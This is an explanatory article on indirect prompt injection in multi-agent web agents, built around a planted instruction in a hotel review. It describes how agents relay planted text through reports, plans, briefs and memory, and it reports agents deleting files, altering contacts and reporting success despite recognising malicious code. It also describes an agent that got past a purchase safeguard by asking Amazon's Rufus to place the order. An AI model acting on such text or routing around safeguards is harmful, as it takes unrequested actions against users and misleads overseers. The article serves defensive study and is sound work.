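# Multi-agent web systems and prompt injection: whether filtering the page protects every agent

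## Web agents, subagents and planted instructions

A web agent is a system in which a large language model operates a web browser for a user. The user states a task in ordinary language, such as finding the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for three nights, and the model reads pages, clicks and types until the task is finished. A multi-agent web system divides this work among several models, or several separately instructed copies of one model, which pass text to one another. Both kinds of system read pages written by strangers, and some of those pages contain text intended to make a language model do something its user never asked for. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

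### The four stages of a web agent

A web agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and stops. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes the loop as sensing, planning and acting. The agent observes the state of a page, reasons about the next step, takes an action such as pressing a button, and then receives the page's new state. In the standard single-agent design, according to *Skim* (2026), every turn of the loop requires a full call to the model, which processes the current page and the history of the run so far. The loop ends when the agent judges the task complete or impossible, or runs out of permitted steps. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it pages, holds its plan and carries out its actions.

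Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, drew a general picture of such harnesses from 40 research papers and 68 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They distinguish four stages:

- Goal interpretation turns the user's request into an internal description of the task, with its objective and constraints. In 85.0% of the projects a language model does this; the other 15.0% pass the request along unchanged.
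- Webpage perception obtains the current page from the browser and decides how much of it the model receives.
- Reasoning and planning produces the next action, or a plan of several.
- Action execution converts a decision such as "press the search button" into an operation on one particular element of the page. Fixed rules do the conversion in 83.8% of the projects and a language model in the rest.

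Goal interpretation happens once, at the start. The other stages repeat with every new page, so a page can influence the run many times. A stage is not the same as a model. Mudryi and colleagues note that open-source agents typically run perception, reasoning and planning in a single iteration, and cite Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, as the typical case.

### What the model receives of a page

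An observation is what the model is given of a page at one step. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) lists three basic forms. The Document Object Model, or DOM, is the browser's tree of everything in the page, including elements that never appear on the screen. The accessibility tree is a leaner structure that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids, with the role and name of each button, link or heading. A screenshot is a picture of the page as a person would see it.

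Harnesses rarely give the model a full DOM, because it often exceeds the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Agent-E, Abuelsaad and colleagues' web agent, lets its browsing model choose whichever of three reduced versions suits the task. These are the text alone, the input fields with buttons and links, or a long and noisy listing of all elements. *Web$hell* (2026) describes AgentOccam as working from a simplified accessibility tree in which each usable element has an identifier. Browser Use combines DOM extraction with the accessibility tree, according to *GapLeak* (2026). Of the 68 projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 67.7% support textual observations and 39.8% support screenshots or rendered layouts, with some supporting both.

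The form in which an agent receives a page matters for security because different forms contain different text. A comment in the page's source code can enter a DOM extract but will not appear in a screenshot. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive, added results from two services that scan internet servers, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. Roughly 70% were in places that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% where the representation kept the page's structural cues. Reducing a page to plain text removes the hidden markup, but it can also remove the evidence that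 a sentence came from an unusual part of the page. Changing the form does not help with a visible instruction, such as a sentence in a customer review, because it will appear in both the extracted text and the screenshot.

### Three ways of splitting the work

Wu and colleagues found that 73.0% of the surveyed projects use a single controller, meaning one decision loop, while 27.0% use several coordinated roles for planning, execution or checking. These figures describe popular open-source projects that the researchers found by searching for "web agent" and "browser agent". They don't measure how many people use each design or how commercial products work internally.

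Agent-E is the clearest case of a planner and an executor inside one harness. Its planner agent breaks the user's task into subtasks and hands them one at a time to a browser navigation agent. The navigation agent starts each subtask with an empty conversation, reads the page, acts, and returns a summary of what it did, or an answer if the subtask was a question. The planner relies on what the navigation agent returns and does not read the raw page itself. Abuelsaad and colleagues chose this arrangement to shield the planner from noise in the DOM and did not present it as a security measure.

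Role names do not determine what each agent reads, though. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) uses three roles: an orchestrator that classifies and routes tasks, a planner that evaluates progress every few steps, and a worker that chooses each action. A planner that evaluates progress needs some evidence about the page, which could be a worker's note or the page itself, depending on what the harness puts into the planner's prompt.

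An **orchestrator with a browsing subagent** holds the user's request, delegates the browsing and receives a report. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this type built at Microsoft Research. The system's Orchestrator keeps a written ledger of facts, guesses and plans. In each round it decides whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, which agent should act next and what to tell that agent. The WebSurfer agent turns each request into a single browser action and reports the new state of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare the arrangement to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but relies on the caller to see and act.

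The comparison is slightly off because WebSurfer returns a screenshot of the page along with its own written description. A visible planted instruction can therefore reach the Orchestrator through both. WebSurfer can also answer questions about a whole document, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to make a long series of requests to scroll.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes a narrower channel between parent and subagent. A subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, receives only one string of text from the parent, and returns only its final message. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. Pages that the subagent opens stay in its own conversation, so the parent receives a report about them but not the pages themselves.

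In some systems, even the browsing agent works from a summary of the page. *WebSwarm* (2026) describes a search system in which parent agents delegate to child agents. When an agent wants a page, it calls a tool that fetches up to 80,000 tokens of it (tokens are the word fragments that models process), has a language model summarise them with the current goal in mind, and returns the summary to the agent. The model that reads the raw page is called inside the tool, so a diagram of the agents could easily leave it out.

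**Agents called as tools.** OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts two patterns. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes control of the conversation and writes the next response. With agents as tools, a manager stays in control, calls specialists for bounded tasks and writes the final answer itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the tool pattern as a tree of agents. The human user talks only to the root agent, and every other agent has exactly one parent, which invokes it and which it treats as its user.

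Because of that last condition, the parent and child agents receive each other's messages differently. The child's output reaches the parent as a tool result, like a database record or a weather report. The parent's message reaches the child as a request from its user, and the child's whole job is to follow such requests. If the parent has copied a sentence from a web page into the request, nothing in the pattern itself marks that sentence as coming from the page.

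Usually the child agent that operates the browser reads the raw page, and the parent reads what the child returns. But in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the parent also receives page content, even though it has no browser tools. This parent, the orchestrator, directs four specialists, for clicking, filling in forms, scrolling and navigating. It receives the page's accessibility tree at the start and the updated page state after each action.

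The three arrangements overlap in practice. Anthropic's subagents are invoked through a tool and also return a written report, and Agent-E's planner resembles a small orchestrator. A list of what enters each model's prompt, and who wrote it, is more useful for judging a system's security than the name of its architecture.

### Indirect prompt injection and attack success rate

In a prompt injection attack, crafted text causes a language model to follow instructions that its operator did not intend. Peters-Gill and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the instructions, from indirect injection, in which an adversary embeds them in a web page, email or document that the model processes during some other task. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the problem to developers combining their own instructions with third-party material in one stretch of natural language, with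 no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between the two. The damage may be limited to a distorted answer when the target is a chatbot, but a web agent can act on what it reads.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials in which the system carries out the attacker's goal. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, counts the runs in which the agent completed the injected task, and verifies this from the final state of the environment rather than the agent's own account. Researchers usually report ASR alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, because an agent could achieve an ASR of zero by refusing every task.

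An agent may follow an attack for a few steps without completing it. In the tests of *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4% of trials and completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for similar behaviour if one counts clicks and the other counts completed attacks. Engaging is still risky, since it may lead the agent to more pages the attacker controls.

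A low ASR can also have causes unrelated to the defence under test. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, reports a separate defence success rate because agents sometimes ignore injected text that the defence never touched. An attack can also fail because the agent is incompetent. Suppose a page contains instructions to download a malicious file, but the agent cannot work the download button. The attack fails for the same reason a legitimate download would, and the owner loses this protection by switching to a model that can work the button.

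Wu and colleagues deal with this by pairing each attack with a harmless version, which removes the malicious content and openly asks the agent for the same interaction, such as clicking the button and completing the download. An agent that completes the harmless version but not the attack has shown some resistance. If an agent fails at both, the researchers leave that trial out of the success rate, because otherwise its inability to do the task would look like caution. Agent-E showed enough ability for its results to be counted on 61.33% of the attack tasks, compared with 85.25% for another harness, Skyvern 2.0.

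### The hotel example

One small system will serve as the running example from here on. A user asks for the best of three hotels, judged by their guests' reviews, and wants the result messaged to a colleague. Three agents share the work:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the browsing subagent's report | Delegate to the two subagents |
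| Browsing subagent | The orchestrator's assignment and the hotel pages | Open and read web pages |
| Messaging subagent | The orchestrator's assignment | Send messages |

The orchestrator asks the browsing subagent to summarize the reviews. The browsing subagent opens the three pages and writes a report. The orchestrator picks a hotel and writes an assignment for the messaging subagent that names the hotel, the reasons and the colleague. The messaging subagent then sends the message. Both subagents treat the orchestrator as their user.

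One reviewer of the second hotel praises the breakfast, then tells any AI assistant reading the review to rank the hotel first and send a copy of its findings to an outside address. The reviewer has an ordinary guest account and no access to the hotel site's code or to any of the agents. Ranking the hotel first alters the data flow, because it changes a value in a message that the system was going to send anyway. Sending a copy adds an action that the user never requested, so it alters the control flow, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as the sequence and selection of an agent's tool calls.

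Reviews make a demanding test because the agents cannot skip them. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which hides untrusted parts of a page from an agent, classes reviews on shopping sites as untrusted, but in the hotel task they are the evidence the user asked for. Some published tests have been easier. In one task from WASP, a benchmark of injections on Reddit and GitLab pages, an agent could comment on an issue without reading its description, which contained the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this task with one in which the right comment depends on the description.

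The example is not typical of planted instructions on the web today. Of the 12,075 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in the public archive, 80.6% came from the site operators themselves and only 220, or 1.8%, came from user interactions such as forum and blog comments. But an outsider can plant an instruction in a review without controlling the site. In the example, the messaging subagent, which is the agent able to send the unwanted copy, never opens a web page.

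## Tracing planted text from the page to the agent that acts

The hotel attack fully succeeds only if the messaging subagent sends a message the user never asked for. That subagent reads only the orchestrator's assignments, so the reviewer's instruction must first pass through two other agents, each of which may copy, reword or drop it. To find out whether the attack can work, a builder has to trace the text through both agents.

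### Drawing the map

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs between two agents if one can pass its output to the other. To trace page text, the graph also needs points for web pages, stored plans, memory files and tools with a model inside them, such as WebSwarm's page-fetching tool. The tracing then takes four steps:

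1. Mark every model call whose prompt contains page content in any form, including summaries and screenshots.
2. Find every later prompt, plan or memory entry that the output of a marked call can influence, and mark it too. Repeat until nothing new gets a mark.
3. List the tools that can change something outside the system or send data out of it. Opening a web page belongs on this list, because an agent can put private data into the address it requests.
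4. Write down every chain of marks that ends at a model able to call one of those tools.

This is a version of taint tracking, an old technique for following untrusted input through a program. In the hotel system it marks all three agents, because the mark passes to the orchestrator with the report and then to the messaging subagent with the assignment.

Such a map is pessimistic because it shows where planted text could go but not how often it gets there. It also doesn't distinguish a word-for-word quotation from a loose paraphrase, although they give the receiving agent very different text. The next table therefore separates the paths by what reaches that agent. The last two paths exist only if the hotel system also has a memory or a second agent that checks the first.

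| Path | What the next agent receives | What it looks like to that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The reviewer's instruction, word for word, in the browsing subagent's report | Something a guest wrote |
| Restated finding | A statement that the second hotel is the best | The subagent's own conclusion |
| Plan | A step for sending the findings to the outside address | The orchestrator's earlier decision |
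| Brief | An assignment to send two messages instead of one | A request from its user |
| Shared memory | A saved note about the hotel or the address | Something the system learned before |
| Second reading | The review itself, on the live page | Material to check |

### Quotations, findings and false error reports

The browsing subagent can do its job well and still pass the instruction on. The orchestrator asked for a summary of the reviews, and a careful summary might quote the odd review that contains the instruction. The browsing subagent has no tool for sending messages, but the orchestrator can delegate to an agent that has one, so the quotation brings the instruction closer to an agent that can carry it out. The quotation does at least give the orchestrator some evidence that a guest wrote the sentence.

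Restating a finding removes this evidence. If the browsing subagent follows the first half of the instruction and reports that the second hotel has the best reviews, the orchestrator receives an ordinary sentence of the kind it asked for, with no command for a filter to detect. It could discover the problem only by comparing the report with the reviews, which it hasn't read.

Agents also report to an orchestrator on how the work went. Triedman and colleagues distinguish this metadata (status reports, error messages and progress updates) from the data that agents produce, and they targeted the metadata in their attack. Their malicious page imitated an error message and presented running a piece of code as the fix. The agent that read the page relayed the error. The orchestrator, which is supposed to recover from errors, then told a code-running agent to execute it.

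The researchers call this a confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here the relaying agent makes a stranger's request look like the output of a trusted agent.

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. The attacker's code was a short program that would open a remote connection and hand over control of the user's computer. An attack counted as a success when the system reached the point of running it. Each combination of system, model, error style and wording of the user's request went through ten trials. With GPT-4o, the web-based attacks had these success rates:

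| System | Page leads to a downloaded file | Page contains the message and the code | Page shows the first attack as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 27% | 25% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 37% | 37% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 30% | 33% |
| Crew AI | 62% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | not tested | not tested |

The 58–90% range applies only to the form of the attack in which the page's text leads the system to download a file and open it. The other two forms, tried only on AutoGen, succeeded in 25–37% of trials. Results also depended heavily on the set-up. MetaGPT ran the code in 90% of trials when the attack began on a web page, but in only 8% when the user asked it to open a malicious file already on the computer.

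The Round-Robin row complicates the explanation, because its agents take turns in a fixed order and no orchestrator decides to call the code-running agent. But every agent can see part of the history of what the others did and reported, so the code-running agent finds the false error there when its turn comes. A system whose agents share a transcript can therefore be open to this attack even without an orchestrator to deceive.

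For comparison, the researchers tried three injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in 0–1% of trials. When they directly asked the systems to run malicious code, GPT-4o never did so and explicitly refused in 72% of trials. They conclude that the hijacking works even where the individual agents resist prompt injection.

The successful attack, however, also consists of instructions planted in a page, so by the usual definition it is an indirect prompt injection. In the comparison, agents that ignored three older templates obeyed text in the form of an error report. This doesn't establish that they would have resisted every injection if they had worked alone. The baselines did not include a single agent facing the same malicious page, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the risk came from dividing the work.

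The logs show that in a multi-agent system, one agent's refusal may not stop the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note that it was dangerous, and the code-running agent executed it.

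All of this dates from March 2025, and the models are several generations old. Later work has used newer models but different designs. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how orchestrators built on 2026 models treat a bad report. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator works with four subagents. The researchers secretly gave one of the four a risky goal, such as ignoring security warnings or carrying out the attack in a poisoned page or file. They tested eight orchestrator models in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 16 systems.

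When another subagent returned evidence that contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still adopted the risky response or let the risky subagent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases on average. The lowest rate among the 16 systems was 48.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a rate of 48.6% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

These percentages are not comparable with the 58–90% from 2025, because Mao and colleagues installed the bad subagent themselves and did not measure how often a page compromises a subagent. Adopting a risky response also doesn't always lead to damage. Kimi-K3 did so in 92.0% of the contradicted cases, yet its runs had the lowest average score for harm in the final state in the same harness, 12.6 out of 100. The narrower finding is that newer orchestrators often keep trusting a subagent despite having evidence against it, which is the kind of misplaced trust the confused-deputy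 attack relies on.

### Plans and briefs

Planted text can have a longer-lasting effect when the orchestrator keeps a written plan. In the hotel system, the orchestrator might read the quoted review, conclude that the task includes sharing the findings with the outside address, and add a step for this. Even if it never reads the report again, it will find that step among its own decisions each time it consults the plan.

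In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) measured what happens once a malicious step is in place. They call the attack plan injection. Using GPT-4o as the deciding model in Agent-E and Browser Use, they wrote malicious content directly into Agent-E's plan or Browser Use's record of the run. The attacker can alter stored context, for example through a compromised browser extension or an outside service that stores the agent's data, but can't change the user's request or the web pages. The results therefore cover only the second half of the path in the hotel example, after the step has moved from the review into the plan.

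The main comparison used 45 web tasks in which the attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, more than 80% of attacks succeeded against each agent, whether the instruction came from a page or from stored context. The researchers then changed the prompt to mark retrieved content as data and added explicit safety rules. On Agent-E, these defences made injections from pages much less successful, but plan injections that connected the attacker's goal to the user's task still succeeded in 46% of trials. The equivalent attack on Browser Use's memory succeeded in 63%.

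The first defence labels only text that comes from pages. The agent writes the plan itself, so a planted step in it has no label.

Patlan and colleagues summarize the advantage as up to three times the success rate of comparable prompt attacks. Elsewhere they use the same factor to compare injections that fit the user's task with unrelated ones. The Browser Use figures of 63% and 19% match this second comparison, so "three times" is best treated as a rough upper figure.

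Separating the planner from the browser helped somewhat. Agent-E's planner compares each step with the user's request, and it rejected every unrelated step that asked for private data. But the protection weakened as the planted step looked more like a natural part of the task.

The kind of question also mattered. In further tests on Agent-E, on-topic injections changed the answer to factual questions in 18.7% of trials and to opinion questions in 94.7%. The request for the best of three hotels is much closer to an opinion question. A planner can detect that a recipe search doesn't require a date of birth, but it has no comparable way to detect that the wrong hotel came first.

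The orchestrator next turns its plan into a brief for the messaging subagent, which receives the planted step as a request from its user. This is boundary laundering, in which untrusted data from one agent reaches the next as if it were a trusted instruction.

How much does it matter where in this exchange the malicious text sits? Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, a benchmark for planner–executor systems, inserted the same attacks at different points. They used 84 tasks from banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and put the attacks straight into the agents' messages, with no web page involved. One system combined GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The other used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles. For attacks that aimed at a harmful action, success depended on position as follows:

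| Where the attack text sits | Counterpart in the hotel system | GPT-5 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's initial input | The user's request | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's message to the executor | The brief | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's message to the planner | The subagent's report | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that corrupting the planner does more damage than corrupting the executor, because a planner's mistake spreads into every subtask that follows. Their tests with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that define each agent's role, partly support this. In the GPT-5 system, harmful actions succeeded 84.4% of the time with a corrupted planner and 70.9% with a corrupted executor. On Gemini, the two rates were equal at about 85%.

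The result is less clear for a web system because a page can't normally write into the planner's initial input. Its text can reach the report and, through the orchestrator, the brief. The GPT-5 system was more vulnerable in the report and the Gemini system in the brief, so the data give no general reason to protect only one. The researchers also count attacks through the report as attacks on the executor, although the planner reads the report.

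When a user typed PEAR's harmful requests directly, the GPT-5 pair carried out 85.0% of them and the Gemini system 83.5%, whereas GPT-4o wouldn't run the malicious code on request in the 2025 experiment. Much of the attacks' success in PEAR may therefore come from models following whatever instructions appear in a message. A builder shouldn't expect the messaging subagent to refuse either, since sending hotel notes to an email address doesn't look harmful.

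### Shared memory

Memory can carry planted text into later tasks. If the orchestrator saves a note that the user's hotel research should also go to the outside address, it may retrieve that note next month when the user asks about a different city. No agent has to open the malicious page again, so inspecting that day's web traffic would reveal nothing wrong.

Patlan and colleagues describe earlier work in which they demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. An injection entered a conversation history that the system shared among users and retrieved automatically. It then redirected cryptocurrency transfers in later sessions, including other users' sessions.

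In one of Mao and colleagues' runs, a planted instruction passed through both a brief and a memory file. The user asked to restore the memory file from a backup, which contained an instruction to delete another file and described the deletion as routine cleaning. One subagent read the backup and reported its contents without changing anything. The orchestrator passed the text to a second subagent and asked it to create the memory file. The second subagent saved the instruction, carried it out, and reported the deletion as part of the clean-up. In the next session, the orchestrator gave the same subagent another cleaning job with the poisoned memory still in place. The benchmark deliberately gives one subagent a risky goal, so the run illustrates the route but can't show how common it is.

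In the PEAR tests, all nine model pairs completed fewer tasks without memory, but the executor usually doesn't need its own access to it. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 86.2% of tasks with shared memory, 86.6% when only the planner had memory, and 69.5% with none. Withholding memory from the executors would stop old page text from reaching them directly, although the planner could still copy it into a brief. However, a pair of Gemini 2.5 models fell from 79.6% with shared memory to 57.5% with planner-only memory, so a builder should measure the effect on task completion before making the change.

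### A checker that reads the same page

A second agent assigned to check the first can be exposed to the same planted text. If a verifying subagent in the hotel system opened the three pages and read the reviews to confirm the ranking, it would also read the planted instruction and be just as likely to follow it.

In a run that Mao and colleagues recorded, the user asked for advice on Python programming from a local web page, which also contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator used Minimax-M3, and its four subagents used Minimax-M2.5, a smaller model from the same company. The first subagent fetched the page and deleted the file before it returned the advice. The orchestrator then assigned a second subagent to verify the work. That subagent fetched the page again, confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics the user wanted, and also carried out the same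 deletion. The final answer presented the advice and did not mention the missing file.

The researchers had given the attacker's goal to one of the four subagents. Since both the worker and the verifier acted on the instruction, at least one of them did so without having been given that goal. This was a single run on a fairly small model, so it can't show how often this happens. But it shows why an independent verifier needs more than a fresh conversation. The verifier had the same model, the same page and the same power to delete files as the worker. It also checked the advice, which was correct, while the damage came from an action the user had never requested.

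A second look at the page can also produce a warning that has no effect. In another run, four subagents read a page about the AI chip market that contained an instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts. One identified the instruction as an injection, but another had already changed the number, and the orchestrator neither checked the contacts file nor restored it.

The timing of a check seems to matter a lot. In runs where all four subagents reported and some evidence contradicted the risky response, the risk still spread 13.4% of the time when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and 56.5% of the time when it did so afterwards. Some of that gap may come from easier cases, where the problem was obvious early. Requiring a check before any change, with Minimax-M3 as orchestrator, barely affected the average harm score, which fell from 17.6 to 17.3 in one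 harness and rose by about a point in the other two. In the first harness, the time per task more than doubled.

These results favour a checker with less access than the worker. In the hotel system, the checker could compare the outgoing messages with the user's original request, which mentions one colleague and no outside address. It could do this without reading the reviews or having a tool for sending messages. Checking the ranking is harder, because a checker that doesn't read the reviews has nothing to compare it with. If a second agent must read them, it should at least have no power to act, and the map should show its report as another path from the page.

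### Agents on the other side of the page

A web agent can also ask for help from an agent that belongs to someone else. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity presented an example at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, they manipulated the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, into adding a shipping address to a signed-in Amazon account and putting a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase. The researchers then had the agent ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

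According to SecurityWeek, the safeguard prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button. Rufus needed no manipulation. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, which draws on a WIRED report, explains that Rufus responded to what appeared to be a genuine request from the customer. The messaging subagent is in the same position when it receives a brief.

The press accounts differ in some details. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) describes a cheap order that Atlas persuaded Rufus to exchange for an Xbox, which may be a second demonstration or a different telling of the first. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had released an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the stronger protections also covered the browser functions of its new ChatGPT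 app. The company planned to retire Atlas on 9 August.

In the hotel system, the browsing subagent may therefore be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. If it can type into a page and the hotel's site has a booking assistant, it may be able to book a room by asking the assistant for one. The map needs an arrow from the subagent to that assistant, and another from the assistant to the user's account. Blocking the "book" button would close only one route to a booking. A spending limit on the payment card, or a rule that the user must confirm each charge with the bank, would apply no matter which agent placed the order.

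## Filters that shorten, flag or rewrite the page

An observation filter removes, hides, flags or rewrites page content before a model reads it, whereas a spending limit reduces the harm after an agent has acted on planted text. Some filters use the page's structure to hide every region that outsiders can write in, regardless of the text. The filters described here depend on the content, and nearly all of them use a language model to judge it. That model can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to fool it.

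### Shortening the page to save tokens

Many filters exist only because pages are long. In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) say that a page's accessibility tree is often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens long. They argue that agents lose track of their task because they reread the whole tree before every action.

In one proposal, a separate model call, the sub-call, reads the whole page together with the user's task. It returns a short list of relevant elements, with each element's purpose, type, current value and location on the page. The main model plans several actions from this list and never reads the raw page. After each action, ordinary code checks for a new web address, a newly visible menu or dialog, a failed action, or a change that the agent didn't cause, such as a cookie banner. The sub-call reads the page again only if the code finds one of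 these.

Gaur and Lane illustrate this with a search for wireless headphones under $200, in which the sub-call reduces a page of 48 listings to six. They ran no experiments, so the example shows only the intended behaviour. They also warn that the sub-call has to predict what the main model will need, which is hard for a vague task such as finding a good anniversary gift. The main model cannot recover an omitted element without another full reading. They add that if a price changes silently, none of the four events occurs and the main model continues to use the old price.

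*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea, using a small model to select the lines of the accessibility tree that are relevant to the user's goal. This more than halved the size of observations on the WorkArena and WebArena benchmarks, with a modest loss of performance. The researchers also report that it made the agent less vulnerable to injection. That is plausible when the injection is in an unrelated pop-up, but the hotel reviews are relevant to the user's goal, so the filter would probably keep the one with the planted instruction.

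The same kind of filter can work between agents. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a supervising agent that monitors messages between agents, tool results and retrieved memories. Simple rules trigger it when an error occurs, an agent repeats itself, or an observation is too long. In the last case, it replaces the observation with a shorter, cleaned version. In the hotel system, such a supervisor could condense a long report from the browsing subagent before the orchestrator reads it.

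On GAIA, a benchmark of difficult questions for general assistants, the supervisor cut the token use of the multi-agent framework Smolagent by 29.7%, while accuracy stayed at 50.9%. Without shortening observations, it cut token use by only 16.0%. On DROP, a reading test, the score fell from 81.1 to 79.8, and Lin and colleagues say the supervisor sometimes compresses long texts too much. They also found that HTML structure and notices of cut-off text, which look like noise, help agents choose their next step.

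Lin and colleagues did not test their supervisor against attacks, and relying on any economy filter for security would be a mistake. Such a filter keeps text that is relevant to the task, and planted text can be relevant too. The model that selects the text also reads the raw page, so it is exposed to planted text as well. If it obeyed the reviewer, it could return only the second hotel, and the main model would have no other version of the page to compare.

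### WebAgentGuard

A guard model is a separate model that reads each observation only to judge whether it contains an attack. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs one while the web agent works out its next action. Both models receive the user's instruction, a screenshot and a reduced version of the page's HTML. The guard writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. If the guard finds no attack, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system asks the user for permission and ends the task if the user refuses.

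A builder has to adapt this rule for the hotel system. The browsing subagent treats the orchestrator as its user, but the orchestrator hasn't seen the page and can't judge the alarm, so the question must go to the human. The guard's verdict must also control the subagent's report, because the report could carry the planted instruction to the orchestrator even if the subagent never clicks anything.

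Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate training pages covering 164 topics and 230 design styles. They inserted instructions from a public collection at random positions in about half the pages. They first trained a small model on 1,921 examples of GPT-5's written reasoning, then trained it on 3,454 pages with a reward for each correct, properly formatted verdict. The finished guard is available in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

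Recall is the share of malicious pages that a guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged pages that are malicious. The larger guard achieved 98.4% recall and 100% precision on 1,000 new pages made in the same way as the training pages. Its recall was between 87.6% and 93.7% on three sets of attacks from earlier papers, one of which shares several authors with WebAgentGuard.

Chen and colleagues also attached the guard to Browser Use running on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without a defence, 84–97% of attacks succeeded in tasks on Amazon, Booking and the BBC. With the larger guard, none succeeded. In the failures they examined, the guard's reasoning mentioned the planted instruction early on, but its final verdict was still "negative".

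### WARD and BrowseSafe

Several of the same researchers then built a successor. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained their guard in three stages:

1. The guard learned general detection from 177,585 samples. In some, the attack was a banner, pop-up or similar element laid over a real web page. In others, it was part of a post, comment, message or product description on one of ten simulated platforms, which is closer to the hotel review. About half the samples were benign, and these included harmless text inserted in the same kinds of places, so that the guard would not learn to flag every notice.
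2. The guard practised on attacks aimed at itself. The researchers took 10,500 malicious samples, added text intended to manipulate the guard's verdict, and mixed them with 10,500 benign ones.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote new attacks, received the guard's reasoning as feedback, and revised each failed attack up to a limit of five attempts. A validator discarded attempts that were not realistic attacks. Those that got past the guard became training material for its next version.

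At each step of a task, WARD reads the user's instruction, the HTML and the screenshot. It returns its reasoning, the attacker's apparent goal, the location of the planted text and a verdict of malicious or benign. Its two versions have only 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with 25 other models. One was BrowseSafe, a guard from Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. These are the recall figures for three of the guards:

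| Test set | BrowseSafe | WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | WARD, 0.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Test, sites not used in training | 19.4% | 85.2% | 99.6% |
| Popup, attacks in pop-up windows | 0.0% | 76.1% | 100% |
| EIA, attacks that steal private data | 94.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench, visual attacks | 0.0% | 78.1% | 100% |
| WASP, attacks on Reddit and GitLab pages | 66.7% | 58.3% | 100% |

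WARD-Test favours WARD, because the researchers produced it with the same method as the training data. The other four sets are better evidence, because their sites, layouts and wording differ from the training data. Three of them also come from other research groups, while the fourth, VPI-Bench, shares several authors with WARD. The breadth of the training data seems to have mattered, since a version of the smaller WARD trained only on attacks laid over real pages had a recall of 76.5% on VPI-Bench.

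BrowseSafe did much better in its maker's own test, Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench* (2025), where it scored 0.904 out of 1, compared with at most 0.863 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But BrowseSafe reads only text, so it can't detect an instruction that appears only in a screenshot, which may account for some of its zeros.

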